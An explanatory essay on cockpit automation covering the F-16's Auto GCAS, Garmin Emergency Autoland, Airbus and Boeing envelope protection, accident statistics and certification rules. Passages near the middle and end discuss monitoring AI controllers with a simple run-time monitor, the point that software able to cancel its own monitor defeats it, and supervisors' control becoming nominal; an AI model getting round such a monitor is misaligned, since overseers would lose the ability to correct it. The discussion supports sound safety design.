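In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) report in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

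The system repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain database.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path meets the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

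The second step lets the system wait. If it checked only where the aircraft was heading, it would react to every steep dive, including those fighter pilots make on purpose.

Engineers based the timing of the system's takeover on "time available", the number of seconds left in which a recovery could still avoid the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds, angles and loads, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and then rated their timing and anxiety. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before that point, so an automatic recovery should not interrupt anything the pilot meant to do.

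Earlier designs used height above the ground instead of time, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Time works better because an aircraft loses height faster in a steeper dive. At a true airspeed of 450 knots, it loses about 570 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 30-degree dive, but only about 100 feet in a 5-degree dive. A fixed height that was safe for the steep dive would trigger the system far too early in the shallow one.

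The F-16 always uses the same recovery, although a computer could in theory calculate a better one for each situation. Engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it from training. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act. The version for the F-35, a newer fighter, first prompts the pilot to respond, as Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

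### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in a surprising order.

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system does not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack or when equipment it depends on has failed. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | The system does not act during landings. The pilot can switch it off or choose a lower level of protection. |
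| 3 | Prevent collisions | The system recovers the aircraft when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer. |

Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system, though they acknowledge that preventing collisions might seem the obvious first priority. There is also a good safety argument for it. Auto GCAS runs on every flight but is needed on almost none. If it pulled a jet up during refuelling, the jet could hit the tanker. If it kept interrupting missions, pilots would switch it off and lose its protection.

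The ranking also determines what Auto GCAS does when its data are doubtful. With a faulty navigation system, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software therefore check for such faults, and Auto GCAS does not act if they find one. The original MCAS had no comparable check between its two sensors.

It is easier to let the automation do nothing in a fighter than in an Airbus. If Auto GCAS stops working, the pilot flies much as F-16 pilots did before 2014. If an Airbus loses its protections, the crew have to fly an aircraft that behaves differently from what they are used to, as on Air France 447. A mistaken Auto GCAS recovery is also less dangerous than most of the false commands in earlier cases, because it normally takes the aircraft away from the ground. On Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, automatic systems responding to false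 data pushed the nose down.

Pilots can accept more risk when a mission requires it. A "norm" setting has buffers large enough for most flying, and a "min" setting reduces them for very low flight. The "min" setting gives less protection, but a pilot who would otherwise have switched the system off still has some.

### Aircraft saved and false alarms

Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a web page of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL, which helped develop the system, Auto GCAS, states there that it can prevent 98% of these. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design target based on past accidents, so it is not a measured success rate.

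Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by late 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). An undated AFRL page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Because the system activates only after an alert pilot would have acted, most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it.

These counts cover only successes, not unnecessary pull-ups or crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate its reliability. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) still lists premature activation among the problems that can disrupt a pilot's flying and damage trust. The U.S. Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

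### Pilots' trust before and after they saw it work

According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, engineers had been working on automatic ground avoidance since at least 1983. Pilots fiercely resisted it, the slides say, even though it could save their lives. Their resistance is understandable, since a false pull-up during combat could be dangerous.

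Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California about what made them trust or distrust the system. The most important factor was its avoidance of false alarms. The pilots wanted the recovery to start late enough not to interrupt them and then use much of the aircraft's capability. They became much more accepting once these worries eased. Seeing the system work also appeared to be a major reason for their trust, along with its reliability in tests, the marks on the display and the familiar manoeuvre.

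However, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The researchers also warned that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the display marks to judge how close to the ground they could get.

The findings are plausible but limited. The fifteen test pilots were a small and unusual group who knew the system far better than an ordinary squadron pilot would. The researchers asked about trust in interviews and did not measure it before and after each pilot's first automatic recovery. The study is therefore good evidence of what pilots cared about, but weaker evidence of how much each factor changed their minds.

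### Lessons for human-AI teams

Hobbs and Li use Auto GCAS as a case study in how people and artificial intelligence (AI) might work together, although the system contains no machine learning. They treat the pilot as a "black box" whose reasoning engineers cannot inspect. A much simpler program, which engineers can inspect, monitors the result and steps in only to prevent a collision. The program does not depend on how the black box works, so a neural network could in principle replace the pilot. Hobbs and Li think this arrangement is the most likely near-term route to certifying such software.

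Hobbs and Li's advice follows the fighter system closely. An automatic response should be simple enough to understand, and people should be able to see it coming without being distracted. It should start only after a competent person would have acted. Designers and users should agree in advance which requirement takes priority, and users should be able to adjust the safety margin to the task. The system must also check itself for faults. Aircraft usually do this by comparing duplicate computers, but Hobbs and Li warn that duplication may not help with AI, which can fail in unfamiliar ways.

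The comparison is weak on the question of who can cancel the monitor. The Air Force lets the F-16's pilot cancel it because it trusts the pilot's judgement. If unproven software were flying, letting the software cancel the monitor would defeat the monitor's purpose, so a person would have to do it. The lessons about trust would then apply to a supervisor who might be less aware of the situation than a pilot at the controls.

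### Garmin's Emergency Autoland

Civil aviation has a related system, Emergency Autoland, for pilots who become unable to fly. Garmin, an American avionics company, developed it after a Learjet lost cabin pressure in 1999 and flew for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota. The FAA first certified the system in 2020, and manufacturers fit it to some small private and business aircraft.

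The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that a pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing one button. The system can also start by itself, for example after an automatic emergency descent triggered by low cabin pressure. It holds the aircraft steady, or climbs if high ground is nearby, while it chooses an airport based on runway size, wind and rain. It then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

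A pilot can cancel Autoland, apparently with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button. Garmin worried that frightened passengers might interfere, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers, to keep their hands away from that button and the flight controls.

Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability from Autoland than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems, which have two or three sets of critical equipment. It argued that without Autoland, the people on board would probably die. Suppose Autoland crashed once in 1,000 uses. Using it would be much safer for passengers whose only pilot has collapsed, but a healthy crew who would crash in only one of 100,000 similar emergencies would face a hundred times the risk if they left the system unsupervised.

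### The first real use, with two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland took over, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, the tower's recording has no other voice from the aircraft, and controllers cleared other traffic out of the way.

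Both pilots were conscious and able to fly. The system engaged automatically, according to the operator's statement quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), and the crew decided to leave it on. AVweb's headline, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, is therefore slightly misleading. The operator said the pilots wanted to keep every available tool and avoid adding complications, and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

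That choice was defensible, because lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices, and an aircraft already flying to a suitable runway gave the crew some protection against this. But Autoland's approved manual limits its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. Autoland also restricted their radio, and another pilot recorded one of them saying that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account, so their reasons are known only through their employer.

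The operator also cited the captain's legal right to depart from rules in an emergency. Pilots usually invoke that right to justify overriding a procedure or a machine, but the operator used it to justify leaving the machine in control. The Air Current thought investigators would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had gone badly, whether or not the pilots had the information to supervise it. They would then have had authority in name only, like the 737 MAX pilots.

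### Why the designs do not transfer directly to airliners

An automatic system would have to pull up earlier in an airliner than in an F-16, at a point when an alert crew might still be planning to turn or level off. By the formula used earlier for China Airlines 006, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 590 feet in a 5 g recovery but about 1,530 feet at 2.5 g, the usual limit for an airliner. At approach speeds, an airliner's wing cannot produce even 2.5 g.

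This would make false alarms more likely near airports such as Bilbao, where aircraft fly towards mountains on a normal approach. A straight pull-up may also not be enough for a less powerful aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that experimental designs for cargo aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres. That gives the aircraft more ways to avoid the ground, but it also means more manoeuvres for engineers to test and pilots to recognise.

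A mistaken recovery can do more harm in an airliner than in a fighter jet, because a fighter pilot wears a harness and trains for high loads, while an airliner may have people walking in the aisle. On Qantas 72, a sudden manoeuvre injured people who were not wearing seat belts, although that aircraft pitched down rather than up.

The fighter system's exclusions would also make it much less useful to an airline. It does not act during landings, so it would probably not have helped Asiana 214. It does not act at a very high angle of attack, so it could not have recovered Air France 447 from its stall. It would be most useful in accidents like the one near Cali.

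Autoland's reliability argument is equally hard to apply to airliners. Airliners have two pilots, and both are less likely to be incapacitated than the single pilot of a small aircraft. An unnecessary activation could replace capable pilots with a less reliable system while hundreds of people are on board. An airline version would therefore need to meet stricter standards and include procedures for conscious pilots, which Garmin largely avoided by assuming that no pilot would be conscious.

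### When the pilot cancels wrongly

Auto GCAS is most dependable when the pilot is unconscious and cannot cancel it by mistake. It is also meant for pilots who have lost track of which way is up, and letting them cancel it is more dangerous. A pilot as disoriented as the China Airlines crew might mistake an automatic roll to level for a malfunction and stop it. A pilot who meant to crash could switch the system off.

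Making the automatic takeover harder to cancel would help in those cases but hurt crews like the one on Lufthansa 1829, who were right to resist. A computer cannot reliably tell these situations apart, because the pilot is resisting it in both.

Designers can still make a wrong cancellation less likely. A pilot who has never experienced a false pull-up has more reason to trust a surprising one, and a confused pilot has little time to fight a familiar manoeuvre that lasts only seconds. Emergency Autoland has neither advantage, because few pilots have seen it work outside a demonstration and it flies for many minutes. A crew short of oxygen would have plenty of time to switch it off.

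## Accident rates, certification rules and the balance of errors

Individual accidents show how each design can fail, but not how often. A fair comparison would also have to count the flights on which a limit prevented a crash, and nobody investigates those. The nearest substitute is to compare the accident records of groups of aircraft with and without envelope protection.

### Airbus's figures on loss of control

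Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) sorts commercial jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and computers that store and fly the route. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and introduced fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Per flight, fourth-generation aircraft have had 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation ones. For hull losses, in which the aircraft is destroyed or not worth repairing, the reduction is 89%. From 2016 to 2025, the fourth generation had no fatal loss-of-control accidents.

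The claim has changed little over the years. Airbus earlier gave a reduction of 89%, and a previous edition of its *Accident Rates*, with data to the end of 2023, gave 90%.

These figures compare aircraft that have envelope protection with aircraft that mostly don't. They don't compare hard limits with soft ones, because the fourth generation, as Airbus defines it, also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, along with Embraer's E-Jets, the Chinese C919 and the Sukhoi Superjet. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, so most of the evidence comes from aircraft with hard limits, but it doesn't show whether soft limits would have done worse.

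### Whether the difference could be luck

Fatal accidents are now so rare that a group of aircraft can go ten years without one by chance. The third generation's rate over the last ten years was about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. If another group had the same underlying rate and made N million flights, the expected number of accidents would be 0.06 × N, and the chance of having none would be

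P(none) = e^(−0.06 × N)

Fourth-generation airliners have made more than 293 million flights since 1988, including about 21 million in 2025. Suppose they made 120 million of those flights in the last ten years and that Airbus's share was 79% throughout.

| Fourth-generation aircraft | Assumed flights in ten years | Accidents expected at the third generation's rate | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
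| All makers | 120 million | 7.2 | about 0.1% |
| Airbus | 95 million | 5.7 | about 0.3% |
| All other makers together | 25 million | 1.5 | about 22% |

Luck is a poor explanation for the Airbus record, but the other makers could have gone a decade with none of the accidents counted here even if their aircraft were no safer than the third generation. The 777 and 787 made only some of those 25 million flights, so the evidence on Boeing's soft limits is weaker still. Airbus and Boeing both had zero such accidents, so comparing them doesn't show whose approach is safer.

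### Age, training, routes and definitions

A difference too large to be luck may still have causes other than envelope protection. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Its 91% figure compares averages over each generation's whole life, so the third generation's average includes the 1980s, when flying in general was more dangerous. Older aircraft also tend to end up with airlines that have less money for training and maintenance, and some fly to airports with poorer equipment and worse weather.

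Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, give a rough idea of how much these other factors matter, because envelope protection does little to prevent them. The fourth generation's rate of fatal excursions is 60% lower than the third's. If general advantages such as newer aircraft and better training caused that whole reduction, and reduced loss of control by the same proportion, they would bring 100 loss-of-control accidents down to 40. Protection would then account for the fall from 40 to 9, a reduction of about 78%. This estimate is crude because training may affect the two kinds of accident differently. Airbus also attributes part of the improvement in excursions to fly-by-wire and better management of the aircraft's speed and height, which would mean that protection accounts for more of the fall in loss of control. Protection probably prevents many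 accidents, though perhaps not quite as many as the headline figure suggests.

Airbus's definitions also affect the figures. Airbus excludes suicides, such as Germanwings 9525, and accidents still under investigation, including the 2025 crash of an Air India 787. Its loss-of-control category excludes accidents caused primarily by a system failure. A crash in which a hard limit acted on a failed sensor could therefore fall into a different category, and the loss-of-control figures would reflect the benefits of protection but not all of its harms. Lufthansa 1829 is absent because nobody died and the aircraft survived, although few flights are more informative about hard limits. The ten-year window also improves the fourth generation's figures, because Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 both crashed before it began.

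Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation because its controls are mostly conventional. Airbus does not list how it classified each accident. If it counted the two MAX crashes as loss of control, they raise the loss-of-control rate for aircraft without envelope protection, even though an automatic function was pushing the nose down in both crashes.

### What researchers have concluded

Human-factors researchers have not settled the comparison either. In *User Centered Design (VII)*, a review of cockpit automation from Zhejiang University, Xu (2021) notes that both manufacturers have extremely low accident rates and concludes that there are too few accidents for a full scientific verdict. Xu wants pilots to keep the final decision at all times and concludes from the MAX crashes that they must be able to interrupt automation quickly, which makes his refusal to declare Boeing the winner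 more credible.

Incident reports far outnumber accidents. Brennan and Li (2017), in *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, searched NASA's database of confidential incident reports from crews. From thousands of reports involving automation, they selected 188, half from Airbus crews and half from Boeing crews, and could use 178. Automation problems started 61 of the Airbus events and 45 of the Boeing events, while mechanical problems were more common on the Boeings. Crews made errors or broke rules in only 40 cases. Brennan and Li found no evidence that either manufacturer's philosophy had harmed crews.

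This is weak evidence that the two designs are equally safe. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of reports, the study cannot show which aircraft has more incidents per flight. Crews also choose what to report, and a pilot saved by a limit may not mention it. Pilots' opinions are no more reliable. Brennan and Li cite research in which pilots tended to favour the type they flew, and an earlier survey in which only Airbus pilots favoured hard limits.

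### What the certification rules require

Regulators have mostly avoided choosing between the designs. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American group of industry and government representatives, produced the safety measure that allows either hard or soft limits on new airliners. According to SKYbrary, Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier all agreed to include envelope protection in future designs. The agreement implies that the main danger is having no protection, which fits the accident statistics better than a preference for either kind of limit would.

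The FAA's best-known study of cockpit automation, published in 1996, concentrated on whether pilots could understand and manage it. According to Xu, the study traced problems to how pilots and automation interact, the design of displays and controls, and training. One concern was the number of ways to make an aircraft climb or descend automatically, since a pilot can easily choose the wrong one or misread what it will do. Asiana 214 later showed how dangerous that could be. Xu also cites the study in support of standardising cockpits across manufacturers in the long term, which would require manufacturers to agree on a common approach to limits.

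A further FAA study, begun in 1999, found 35 human-factors problems in the certification rules. The agency decided that amending individual rules would not be enough, and regulators wrote a new one, 25.1302, that treats the cockpit as a whole. EASA adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013. Manufacturers must show that the equipment suits pilots' abilities and helps them do their tasks and manage their mistakes. A manufacturer could satisfy the rule with either a hard limit that contains a mistake or a soft limit that alerts the pilot to one.

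American regulations are more specific about autopilots. They require a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, and they prohibit it from creating a potential hazard when pilots apply force to the controls against it. If a pilot makes the predictable mistake of pushing on the column without first disconnecting the autopilot, it must not, for example, trim the aircraft in the opposite direction until the aircraft becomes hard to control. The rule does not require that the pilot's force always override the autopilot. It also concerns the autopilot rather than the control law, so it does not forbid an Airbus from limiting a pilot who is flying by hand. For the same reason, it did not cover MCAS, which operated only with the autopilot off.

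### The FAA's reasoning on the 737 MAX in 2026

In autumn 2026, the FAA had to decide whether a new software fault on the 737 MAX was dangerous. The fault came from a routine update to cockpit software supplied by GE Aerospace, and it can appear when a crew abandon a landing and then change their planned route. The autopilot switches to a simpler form of pitch control, and the pilots may have to do by hand some of what it normally does. One customer had told Boeing about the problem in November 2024, according to The Brussels Times, and Boeing had planned a permanent fix for 2028 before deciding to speed it up.

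On 2 October, an FAA review board found that the fault was not a safety concern. The agency explained that "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Versprille, 2026, *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*). Boeing would send airlines a bulletin on how to respond, and the FAA would issue its own bulletin drawing attention to Boeing's.

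The second half of that explanation matters as much as the first, because the 737 MAX crews of 2018 and 2019 also had full control on paper but received confusing indications. A trim procedure became compulsory after the first crash. After the second, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) went further and required new flight control software. The 2026 fault is also milder, because it takes help away from the pilots without moving the aircraft against their commands.

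Even with control of the aircraft and clear indications, a crew may struggle if they have too much to do. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some industry officials worried about overloading pilots already busy at low altitude, perhaps in bad weather. Southwest and United asked Boeing for new aircraft with the earlier software. An airline can easily avoid even a small risk by asking for a different version, so these requests do not prove the FAA wrong. But the agency's published reasoning does not specify how much extra work a crew can safely handle after an abandoned landing. The pilots of Air France 447 had a flyable aircraft and a correct stall warning, yet still failed when the automation suddenly left them with more to do.

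The decision removed an obstacle to certifying the largest version of the aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the FAA approved it later in October, so airlines have until October 2029 to fit existing MAX aircraft with the angle-of-attack and alerting changes that Congress required.

### Europe's levels of authority for AI

European regulators have gone further in writing down who should be in charge when the software uses artificial intelligence. Xu describes three levels in the AI roadmap that EASA published in 2020.

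| Level | What the AI does | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists the pilots | Control the flight |
| 2 | Works with the pilots as a partner | Remain fully responsible for flying and monitoring |
| 3 | Handles normal operation without human action | Supervise and keep the final control |

EASA expected the industry to first develop AI that assists pilots, then AI that cooperates with them from 2024 to 2028, and then highly autonomous systems from 2029 to 2035. A person would still have the final say in the last stage.

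This is a stronger promise than EASA makes about ordinary flight control software, since it certified the A350 without requiring that pilots be able to override its load limit. The reason for the difference is that engineers can specify in advance exactly when a conventional limit will act, whereas Xu warns that systems which learn may produce results their designers did not expect. But a supervisor's final control at level 3 could easily come to exist in name only. Xu notes that people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, so the person with the right to intervene may be the least prepared to do so.

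### A balance of errors

A hard limit and a soft limit make different mistakes, and a simple calculation shows what would decide between them. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in every 100 million flights:

- pilots make 10 wrong commands that would be fatal if the aircraft obeyed them;
- one pilot needs to exceed a limit to survive;
- a protection activates falsely twice, and each time everyone dies unless the pilot overpowers it.

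A hard limit stops all 10 wrong commands but results in 3 accidents, the one in which the pilot needed to exceed the limit and the two with false activations.

A soft limit stops a wrong command only if the pilot gives way when the controls resist. Call the share of wrong commands that pilots drop s. Suppose also that the pilot who needs to exceed the limit fails to push through it 10% of the time, which costs 0.1 accidents, and that pilots fail to overpower 20% of false activations, which costs 0.4. The total is

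soft-limit accidents = 10 × (1 − s) + 0.1 + 0.4

The two designs are equally safe when this equals 3, at s = 0.75. If pilots drop 90% of their wrong commands, the soft limit leads to 1.5 accidents, half as many as the hard limit. If they drop only half, it leads to 5.5, and the hard limit is much safer. The better design therefore depends on how often a frightened or confused pilot drops a wrong command in response to the soft limit.

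The break-even point also moves when the other numbers change.

| Change to the invented numbers | Hard-limit accidents | The soft limit is safer if pilots drop more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 75% of wrong commands |
| Better sensors cut false activations from 2 to 0.2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| Crews manage to switch off the hard limit in half of the false activations | 2 | 85% |
| False activations rise from 2 to 6 | 7 | 43% |
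| Pilots make only 2 fatal wrong commands instead of 10 | 3 | any share, even none |

Better sensors strengthen the case for hard limits, as does an off switch that crews know how to use. Soft limits become more attractive as pilots improve, because hard limits then have fewer mistakes to prevent and their own errors matter more.

The balance of errors can also differ between limits on the same aircraft. A hard bank limit does very little harm by this measure. An angle-of-attack limit does harm mainly through false activations, and a load-factor limit does so mainly by stopping a pilot who needs to exceed it.

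### Which terms real data could supply

Airlines already collect recordings from ordinary flights. On Airbuses, these could show how often pilots push against a limit, and simulations could estimate how many of those commands would have been fatal without it. On the 777 and 787, the recordings could show how often pilots give way when the controls resist. But we need to know how often they give way in the worst cases, when they may be disoriented or convinced that the instruments are wrong, and their readiness to correct a careless turn in daylight tells us little about that. Simulator trials that surprise the pilots would be better evidence, although the pilots would still know they were not in danger.

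Sensor records can give a rough rate of false activations, like the one Australian investigators calculated after Qantas 72, though frozen vanes would add to it. The number of pilots who need to exceed a limit is the hardest to estimate, because a recording shows what load the pilot pulled but not whether a gentler recovery would have worked. Four decades later, it is still unclear whether one would have worked on China Airlines 006.

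The calculation also assumes that pilots behave the same way in both aircraft, which may not be true. A pilot who trusts a hard limit may fly closer to it, as the captain did at Habsheim, or may pull harder and sooner in an emergency, as Airbus intends.

Accident totals would take far too long to settle the question. Suppose the true rates were 3 accidents per 100 million flights with hard limits and 5.5 with soft ones, as in the example where pilots abandon half of their wrong commands. Each design would need about 540 million flights for the gap to reach twice its statistical uncertainty. At the 2025 rate of flying, that would take more than 30 years for Airbus aircraft and more than 120 for all other fourth-generation aircraft combined.
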